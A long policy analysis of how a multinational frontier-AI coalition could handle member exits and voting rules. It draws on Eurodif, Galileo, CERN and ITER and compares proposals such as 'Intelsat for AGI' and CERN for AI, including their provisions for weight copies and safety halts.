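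Hosting the plant helped France throughout. According to Genton's report, the benefits of the French site included protecting the secrets of the enrichment process and removing the political risk of depending on a plant abroad. The partners had no access to the technology, so Iran could not take it home. France also held the loan, which Eurodif could freeze.

### Britain and the satellites it helped pay for

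Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, broadcasts an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, called the Public Regulated Service, and an open signal that any phone can use. Britain helped design and pay for both. When it left the EU, it lost access to the encrypted signal but could still use the open one.

Britain also got no refund. Forces News' *Britain Looks To Its Own GPS After EU Blocks Access To Galileo* gives a common estimate of what Britain had spent, £1.2 billion. But Britain had paid into the EU's general budget, not into Galileo, and a minister told Parliament in 2021 that nobody could attribute a share of the programme to Britain (Callanan (2021), in *Galileo System*). In December 2017 Britain and the EU had agreed to leave the EU's space assets out of the financial settlement. The UK government complained in its *Technical Note* the following year that Britain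 had accepted this only because it expected to keep full access.

Britain did better with the European Investment Bank, where each state has a recorded amount of capital. According to a committee of the UK Parliament, Britain is being repaid over 12 years the €3.5 billion it had paid in. A coalition that wants to be able to refund members should therefore keep a separate account for each one from the first payment.

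Britain and the EU quarrelled more over access to Galileo's security work than over money. Britain was willing to give up its place at most Galileo meetings, but it wanted to attend those on security, see the security-related technical information and make the secure parts of its own receivers. The European Commission was already excluding it from security discussions about Galileo's development after 2019. In a letter of January 2018, the Commission had argued that British involvement in them "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. Britain could still have used the encrypted signal under a security agreement, according to The Independent. Britain refused because its defence ministry and cyber security centre advised against relying on secure technology that it had not been fully involved in developing (Defence Online).

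British forces nevertheless rely on the American GPS, which Britain does not control either. So the objection was probably more about how far Britain trusted the owner after a bitter split than about using somebody else's system. A state that leaves an AI coalition may likewise have to choose between using a model it can no longer inspect and going without.

The prime minister, Theresa May, announced in November 2018 that Britain would build its own satellites, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion. Her successors gave up that plan. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) describes a cheaper set of measures, including £248 million for a national timing centre and £71 million for a network of ground-based radio transmitters. These measures should protect Britain against a loss of satellite signals, but they do not replace a global system.

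The EU was affected too. Before Britain left, the EU moved a back-up security centre from near Southampton to Spain, as Iptegrity's *Ground control to Mrs May* reports. The British government had warned that excluding its companies could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost up to €1 billion. *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the encrypted service was still only approaching initial operation in July 2026. There is no evidence that Britain's exclusion is the reason.

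Britain and the EU found it easier to resume cooperation where secrecy mattered less. Britain rejoined Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, in January 2024, under an agreement that runs to 2027. Most Copernicus data is free for anyone to use.

### Russia at CERN and ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, while ITER kept Russia as a full member.

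Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its institutes worked there under a five-year renewable cooperation agreement. The CERN council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and later chose not to renew the agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024. The council did not have to prove a breach for either decision. Several hundred researchers at Russian institutes lost their access, though those who had moved to institutes elsewhere could continue. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow that Russia largely funds.

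A full member would have been harder to remove. CERN's convention lets two-thirds of the member states expel a member that fails to meet its obligations under it, but it is not clear that invading another country counts as such a failure.

ITER's agreement has no expulsion clause, and adding one would need Russia's consent. The general law of treaty breach would not have helped remove Russia, because it covers only breaches of the treaty in question, and Russia kept making its parts for the reactor. Even if Russia had stopped, the other six members, including China and India, would have had to act unanimously.

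Like the rules, the equipment made it easier for CERN than for ITER to do without Russia. The detector parts that Russian institutes had already built for CERN stayed in place, and CERN could arrange replacements for what Russia had promised but not yet delivered, at a cost of tens of millions of Swiss francs. For ITER, Russia was making one of the six large ring-shaped magnets, about nine metres across, along with superconducting cable and some of the devices that heat the plasma. A new supplier would have needed years to learn the work. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, eight months into the war.

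The rules and the equipment both favoured a break at CERN and continuity at ITER, so the two cases can't show which mattered more. But a coalition can control both. It could give less trusted partners agreements that expire, and avoid depending on any member for a part that nobody else can make.

### What an exit clause has to settle

Refunding a member that leaves is difficult once its money has been spent on chips. Suppose a member pays €1 billion towards a cluster that should last five years, and leaves after two. Spreading the cost evenly over five years leaves €600 million unused. The chips might sell for much less than that, and the coalition may have no cash to pay with. It could pay in instalments, as the European Investment Bank is doing with Britain, or find another member to buy the share. If the coalition expelled the member for a breach, it should also deduct the cost of the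 damage from the refund.

When a country that hosts shared machines leaves, the machines can be worth more than the refund it is owed. If it is owed €600 million and has €900 million worth of machines, the obvious solution is for it to keep them and pay the other members the difference. If it doesn't pay, the others lose €300 million, which they can recover only from any of the host's property they can reach. They could limit the loss in advance by never putting much more equipment in a country than its government has paid for, or by holding a deposit from the host in a bank elsewhere.

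Patents are easier to divide than trade secrets. ITER's members have royalty-free rights to use one another's project inventions in publicly funded fusion research, and an AI coalition could let a departing member keep the licences it had when it gave notice. The coalition's agreement can also forbid former members to publish or pass on trade secrets, such as the methods that make a training run succeed, but their engineers will still remember some of them.

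Those engineers also need some protection. A government that leaves may order its citizens back or press them for information, while the coalition may suspect them of disloyalty. CERN went by the institute a scientist worked for rather than their nationality. An AI coalition could employ its staff directly and let them stay if their government leaves, with new security checks for people who handle the weights.

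Users did not cause the dispute, but they may depend on the model for medical or public services. The coalition could promise them access at cost for a year after a member's exit, which is long enough to move to another provider. Whoever runs the model can still break this promise, so important services would need a tested alternative before any member leaves.

### Leaving with a copy

A machine can be in only one place, so the other members lose any machine that a departing member keeps. But model weights can be copied, so a departing member can take the most valuable thing the coalition owns without depriving the others of it.

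This changes when a member wants to leave. Let *v* be the value to it of the coalition's next model, *c* its share of the cost, and *r* what it could still get from its copy of the old model over the same period. If leaving means losing the old model, the member gains by staying as long as *v* is greater than *c*. If it can keep its copy, it gains by staying only when

*v* − *c* > *r*

Suppose the next model is worth €1.5 billion to the member and would cost it €1 billion, while the old copy is still worth €600 million. Staying would bring a net €500 million and leaving with the old copy would bring €600 million, so the member would leave even though the next model is worth much more than it costs. The best time to leave is just after one model is finished and before paying for the next.

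A deposit that members forfeit if they leave would correct this. In the example, any deposit above €100 million would be enough, and a smaller one would do if the copy went out of date faster. The coalition could also count the copy as the leaver's refund, which seems fair when the leaver takes home what it paid for.

But the copy also protects its owner. A member without one might accept terms that cost it almost the whole €1.5 billion, because leaving would bring it nothing, while a member with one would refuse to pay more than €900 million. So a coalition that keeps every copy under joint control, for example with a divided key, removes the temptation to leave but also makes it easier for the majority to exploit the members who stay.

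The remaining members may also lose more than they first notice, because they keep the model but can't stop the leaver's companies from using it to compete or its army from adapting it. Asking the leaver to delete its copy achieves little, since inspectors who watch technicians wipe one set of disks may not know whether another exists. A better clause would require the leaver to keep guarding the weights and not publish them after it exits. The founders have to write this into the treaty, because under the general law a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it.

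### How hard leaving should be

The case for easy exit is that it restrains the majority. Suppose six of nine members vote to give their own companies most of the machine time. If the other three can leave with a fair refund, the six must replace that money, so they have a reason to compromise first. Laurence Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that states may also join sooner and accept stricter obligations if they know they can leave.

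Making it hard to leave protects members that have already invested. Suppose ten states split a bill of €10 billion a year equally, and none will pay more than €1.2 billion. If two leave, the remaining eight would have to pay €1.25 billion each, so they would all leave too. Each government might have been happy with the original arrangement, but none can safely order chips years ahead if two others can end the project by leaving.

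ITER is hard to leave. Members could not withdraw in the first ten years, a member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction costs, and the host can't withdraw at all. These terms have probably helped ITER survive its delays, but they also made members keep paying for a project that was badly managed for years.

Easy exit also protects some members more than others. A state with its own chips and developers can credibly threaten to leave, while a small state that depends on the coalition cannot. An exit right meant to restrain the majority may therefore give the largest contributor something close to a veto.

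The best arrangement for AI is probably to commit members for one generation of chips at a time and let them leave freely at the end of each. Members could pay their share of everything ordered during that time. They should be able to leave early, with a refund, if the others change the basic terms against their will, such as by allowing military use of a model meant for civilian work. The host would need to give longer notice than other members, because they might have to build a new site before it left.

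## Which decision rules have been proposed for a shared frontier AI project, and would they hold?

Before a government pays for a joint frontier model, it will want to know how often the others could outvote it, and whether winning a vote would change anything. Researchers have proposed at least six ways to organise such a project. Only two specify how governments would vote, and only one of those, "Intelsat for AGI", includes enough numbers to calculate each member's power.

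### Who decides in each plan

MacAskill turned his case for copying Intelsat into a plan called "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026 with a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The plan leaves out Taiwan because that might make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI for them.

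*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. EU states and their close neighbours would found it with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each government would have a representative on the board and votes that depend partly on how much it invests. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, but the founders would negotiate the exact threshold later.

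That missing number could determine who has a veto. If 30 states shared half of the votes equally and the other half in proportion to investment, and Germany provided 20% of the money, Germany would have 11.7% of the votes. It would need allies to block a major decision that required two thirds of the votes, but could block one alone if it required 90%. The European Commission might also get a seat with the power to break ties. That power would matter only for decisions made by simple majority, so it would not help with major decisions.

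Two plans do not specify how members would vote. Abecassis and colleagues propose no votes or quota. They want governments to oversee a leadership that can act independently, and they warn against the long search for consensus that slowed some earlier projects. Tan and colleagues would build their "Airbus for AI" from national laboratories and companies, such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The members could merge, form a cooperative like the early Visa, or keep much of their independence in a federation. Shareholders would control a merged company, while a cooperative might give each member one vote.

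In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies, but doubts that the allies would get votes. He thinks consensus, one vote per state, and an IMF-style mixture of equal and contribution-based votes could all cause gridlock or let the others outvote the United States. He expects the US government to decide after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. One of his models is the F-35 fighter programme, where allies share the cost and get different levels of access.

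Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that private companies continue to build AGI and that people, funds and governments anywhere be able to buy shares in them. This would require no new international organisation. The host state would tax and regulate the companies, so either a company or its government could stop a project. A foreign government would have only a shareholder's vote, which would not have protected it from the American order of June 2026.

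By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states jointly stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus.

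| Plan | Members | Votes and vetoes | Management | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others that buy shares | By share of ownership, with an American veto | Companies under contract | Benefits if they stop frontier training |
| CERN for AI | European states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Partly by investment, threshold undecided | A director, with two expert boards | Limited access for partial members |
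| Oxford-led blueprint | Middle powers | Not specified | Independent leadership that states oversee | Some could be research partners |
| Airbus for AI | Laboratories and companies from middle powers | Not specified | Commercial managers | Could buy access |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | None for allies | The US government, with companies | Rivals might receive safety information |
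| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders vote, and the host state regulates | Private companies | Could become shareholders |
| Ban on superintelligence | Any state, but only two on the council at first | Consensus, with a veto for each council member | A technical body | No access to large clusters of AI chips |

### What 52% of the votes can do

Intelsat for AGI would give the United States 52% of the project and the other eight founders a combined 15%. It would reserve another 10% for countries "in good standing", defined as those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. The remaining 23% would be for later buyers. Companies and individuals could buy some of it, but only countries would have votes.

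Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. It would have 100% of the voting power on these decisions under the Banzhaf index, as it did on ordinary decisions in the first Intelsat.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what values it may give the model, deploying a model, publishing its weights and changing the treaty. The United States could veto any of these decisions, because the others would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block a decision by withholding consent.

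The proposal also requires the founders' consent, which is the allies' main protection, but the draft treaty that accompanies it requires only two thirds of the votes.

The draft also doesn't specify which shares count towards the total. If all shares count, including unsold ones, the nine founders together start with 67%, barely more than two thirds, so they would need almost complete agreement. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and would be the only founder whose vote the others didn't need.

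The result changes completely if unsold and company-owned shares don't count. Suppose the reserved shares carry *r* percentage points of votes and governments have bought another *c* points. The American share of the votes is then

52 / (67 + *r* + *c*)

This is at least two thirds whenever *r* + *c* is 11 or less. Before governments buy any of the 23%, *r* is at most 10 and *c* is zero, so the United States would have at least 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then make even major decisions alone. If companies bought the entire 23%, it would keep that power permanently.

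| Which shares count | American share of the votes | Who can pass a major decision under the draft treaty | Who can pass it if founders must also consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, but only the founders vote | 52% | The United States and practically all the other founders | The same |
| Founders' and reserved shares only | 67.5% | The United States alone | The United States and any five other founders |
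| All shares, with governments voting all of them | 52% | The United States and anyone else with 14.7% | The United States and five other founders, if supporters have another 14.7% between them |

The Banzhaf index shows how much depends on these details. In the second row, the American index is 100% under the draft treaty. If the founders' consent is also required, the United States needs at least five of the eight other founders. The United States is critical in all 93 groups of founders that meet this requirement. Each other founder is critical in the 35 groups where it is one of exactly five that join the United States. The American index falls to 93/373, or 25%, and each other founder has 9%. If all nine founders had to agree, each would have 11%.

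Forethought describes the United States as having 52% of both the votes and the shares, which suggests that all shares should count toward the vote. The treaty could state this in one sentence, or cap the American share of the votes at 52%. It should also include the founders' consent.

The list of major decisions may matter even more than the percentages. Members would need the organisation's permission to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project, but the list does not include granting that permission, changing the limit or pausing a training run. The list gives examples and may not be complete, but as it stands, the United States could apparently let an American company train a frontier model outside the project and refuse a Japanese company the same permission.

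### Releasing a model

Suppose the United States wants to publish a model's weights. The other Five Eyes countries agree, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany object. Under Intelsat for AGI, six of the nine founders must consent and only five do, so the weights stay private. Under the draft treaty's voting rule alone, the United States could publish them without the votes of the four objectors. Depending on which shares count, it might need votes from its Five Eyes partners and later buyers, or no other votes at all.

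If the other eight all wanted to publish the weights and the United States did not, the weights would stay private. Privacy is a sensible default because publication is irreversible, but this rule would give the American government more power to keep a model for itself than it would give the allies to share one.

In the proposed CERN for AI, a board of independent experts would advise on releases, and the member states would approve the important ones. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that models whose weights are not made public should normally be licensed to trusted companies. Expert advice could make it harder for a government to hide a commercial motive behind a safety argument. But the proposal sets no voting threshold for approval, so it is unclear how many states would have to object to stop a release.

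Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose whether to license the model, serve it from one place or publish it. They argue that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a technology, so a joint project would spread it more widely than a single state would. This is true if the technology spreads by default and members must vote to stop it. But if release requires a supermajority, their different interests make withholding more likely.

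In Tan and colleagues' plan, members share the first and most expensive stage of training, then adapt the model and run it in their own data centres. This avoids many arguments about language, culture and local law. But every member that adapts the model needs the weights or some other way to change them. If each member has a full copy, a joint vote against release would be hard to enforce.

### An urgent halt

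If tests during training suggested that a model could help people make biological weapons, the United States could halt the run alone under Intelsat for AGI, provided a pause counts as an ordinary decision. If the United States wanted to continue, the other eight founders could not outvote it. To stop the run, they would have to use the kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of all founding countries could operate.

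Forethought does not specify how many leaders would have to act together to stop a run. If one is enough, false alarms could stop many safe runs. If six are needed, as they are to unlock the weights with the divided key, the United States and any three allies could keep a dangerous run going. Three would be a reasonable compromise, for the reasons that apply to safety halts generally.

The draft treaty also requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, which may be a better safeguard. The policy sets out the precautions the project must take as models become more capable, and it needs two thirds of the votes to pass. Members could use it to require a pause after certain test results, without a vote in an emergency. They would still need independent testers, because a company that wants to continue has a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favor.

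Petropoulos and colleagues rely more on rules that members agree in advance. Their safety framework sets thresholds for stricter precautions, and a separate governance plan lists events that would change how the organisation works. For example, a very capable model might trigger tighter vetting of staff or an extra approval before release. The executive director could halt a run immediately as part of managing the laboratory.

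An executive director who refused to halt would be harder to deal with. The expert board and the director of security share responsibility for making sure staff follow the safety framework, but the executive director can dismiss the director of security. The member states could replace the executive director, although that might take too long. They could solve this by letting the expert board impose a short pause on its own.

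The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose makes it difficult to start a risky training run. Inspectors from the United States and China must both give written approval for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities. Its director-general can also change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council confirms it. Either country could therefore wait a month for a tighter limit to lapse, and could probably veto a pause sooner.

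Deadlock would still do less damage here than in a project that builds models, because the existing ban remains in force if the United States and China cannot agree on a change. The danger is that the ban becomes too loose over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run of the same size could produce a model that would once have needed 27 times as much computation. They propose restricting research to slow this trend. If that failed, both governments would have to agree to a lower limit.

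### When the largest member ignores a vote

If most founders of Intelsat for AGI refused to deploy a new model and the United States deployed it anyway, the United States could veto any penalty against itself, because enforcing the treaty is a major decision. The draft does not create a court or require arbitration. A simple improvement would be to bar members from voting on their own breaches, as many organisations do in disciplinary cases.

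The allies' other protection is physical. Half of the compute would be outside the United States, and six founders would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures would not stop the United States from using the model if it already had an unencrypted copy. The allies could also withhold chipmaking machines, but that would slow only future American projects.

Forethought mentions similar threats when explaining why the United States might join. Allies could refuse to supply equipment, sell it to China, keep their citizens from working on American projects or build a rival system. Forethought acknowledges that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close. It also argues that the threats need not be very convincing, because the United States would give up little under the plan and would still control most decisions.

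The allies' threat to build a rival system would weaken after they joined. They would have promised not to train frontier models elsewhere, so they might need years to build an alternative if the United States broke the agreement. They should therefore keep enough chips and staff to restart a programme of their own. This would make the joint project somewhat more expensive, but the United States would be less likely to ignore them.

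Belfield's proposal gives allies no votes. He thinks the United States would still have to keep most of them reasonably satisfied, because they could withdraw their money, experts and future equipment. But he would put the main clusters in the United States, under the protection of its security services, so an ally that left would lose the use of machines it had helped pay for. He considers a rival project without the United States a poor second choice, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection.

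CERN for AI would be less exposed to this problem, because no member would be as dominant as the United States. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the members suspend a state's votes, limit its access or expel it for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission. With the same legal form as EuroHPC, the laboratory would probably come under the same court, but Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have to agree to that court or another one.

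### Should states build a frontier model together?

Abecassis and colleagues think that without a shared frontier AI project, middle powers would have to either adopt foreign AI and depend on its suppliers, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but their licences can restrict military or commercial use, and governments may stop companies from publishing the most capable ones. The case for a joint project is that it would give members a model they controlled. Even if it never reached the frontier, the project could train engineers, collect useful data and help public services use AI.

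Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the talent is available. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 work in or come from a country other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left long ago and now have well-paid jobs in California. It shows that many leading researchers have a personal connection to a possible member, not that they would move back. An interesting project might persuade some of them to return, but probably only if it had enough compute.

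The most fundamental objection, from Scher and colleagues, is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably follow human wishes, so a joint project could be as disastrous as a private one. Having more governments on the board would not solve this technical problem. Scher and colleagues would delay development until researchers had a long record of solving such problems, which might take decades. They accept a globally monitored project as one possible way to resume development later.

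Forethought, by contrast, wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down when the technology becomes dangerous. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and would "gladly trade" that for more control over its development. The trade is worthwhile only if the project does slow down at that point. Under the proposed rules, that seems to depend mainly on the US government, since the allies could not win a vote for a pause without it.

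### Slowness and leaks

Forethought accepts that bureaucracy could make a joint project too slow to keep up with competitors, or lead it to manage dangerous technology badly. It proposes having few founding members and letting the United States settle most questions alone. This would probably work, but the allies would give up influence over everything except major decisions.

Tan and colleagues would start with two laboratories and later have perhaps four, not 20. They estimate that ten people could make a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing time. Because the product would use existing open models, it would test whether the partners can work together and find customers, not whether they can build a frontier model. If the company failed to grow, they would want a planned shutdown, which could prevent governments from supporting it indefinitely to save jobs.

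Petropoulos and colleagues point out that EuroHPC began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A new treaty organisation would probably take years. But EuroHPC has repeatedly extended the gigafactory deadlines, so a quick start does not guarantee quick decisions later, especially when governments still have to find the money.

More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. But he notes that several other Soviet spies were Americans, and that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He proposes strict vetting and secure buildings to protect the project. Many AI researchers would dislike travel restrictions and windowless rooms without personal phones, though, and some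 would refuse to work there.

Petropoulos and colleagues would instead limit what each member can see. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and join only projects with lower security requirements. This makes leaks less likely but creates a permanent group of contributors with little influence.

### Leaving out most of the world

Forethought calls its own choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but argues that the realistic alternative is a single country making all the decisions. Countries in good standing would get access to AI services, promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the reserved 10% of the shares. The project would divide half of these shares equally among them and half by population.

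These shares would bring money but hardly any influence. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the project and Dominica about 0.03%. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so neither would have one unless it bought more. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade, which makes it hard to call their acceptance voluntary.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a fuller defence of a small democratic coalition. It argues that the first project to build AGI might gain such a large technological lead that it effectively became a world government. Replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. The paper concludes that most of the gain comes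 from avoiding dictatorship.

This argument is strong against rule by one person but weak as a case for excluding everybody else, because counting people in multiples of ten makes several billion of them look unimportant. It also works only if the coalition's members actually share control. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States could make most decisions alone, so the other governments would add much less protection against an authoritarian American leader than their membership suggests.

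Another concern in the paper is that a worldwide democracy might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But the question was about national government, and people who would accept a strong leader at home might still oppose one who controlled AI for the whole world.

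Forethought also rejects one vote per state, because it favours people in small countries. If votes were allocated by population, a state could gain votes by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise more children, if AI made this possible. Forethought therefore prefers fixed weights, but acknowledges that these could become very unfair as populations changed.

### One project instead of several

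A joint project could also concentrate power. Belfield estimates that it might eventually reduce the number of leading AI projects from about four to one, and he admits that a single project would need strong supervision by courts and legislators. He ranks an allied partnership above private companies and a purely American government project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, not measurements.

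Forethought considers a monopoly partly desirable because a project with no close competitors can pause without being overtaken. It expects members to demand checks on one another, but concentrated power is still one of its main doubts about a shared project, and it thinks well-regulated private companies might be better. Bostrom's approach would keep several companies and spread their profits through widespread share ownership. Critics object that this would make the founders and early investors of AI companies enormously rich, while defenders reply that governments could tax them. Neither widespread ownership nor taxation would prevent the host government from controlling the companies.

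### The case for temporary rules

Forethought would make the first arrangement temporary because so much could go wrong. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought argues that nobody can now design a good world government for such an unfamiliar future, and that people will do better after more thought and with help from AGI.

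Temporary voting rules would also help governments reach an agreement. A state that dislikes its share of the votes can accept it more easily for a few years than forever. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat when the members replaced the temporary rules.

But the United States still needed its satellite partners in 1973. Once it had AGI, it might need its allies much less, and Forethought's deadline for new negotiations could fall up to five years after that. The United States could also veto any change to the treaty, and the draft has no rule for what happens to the votes if the talks fail. The allies would do better to require new negotiations on a fixed date, earlier than anyone expects AGI, while the United States still needs their chips, money and researchers.
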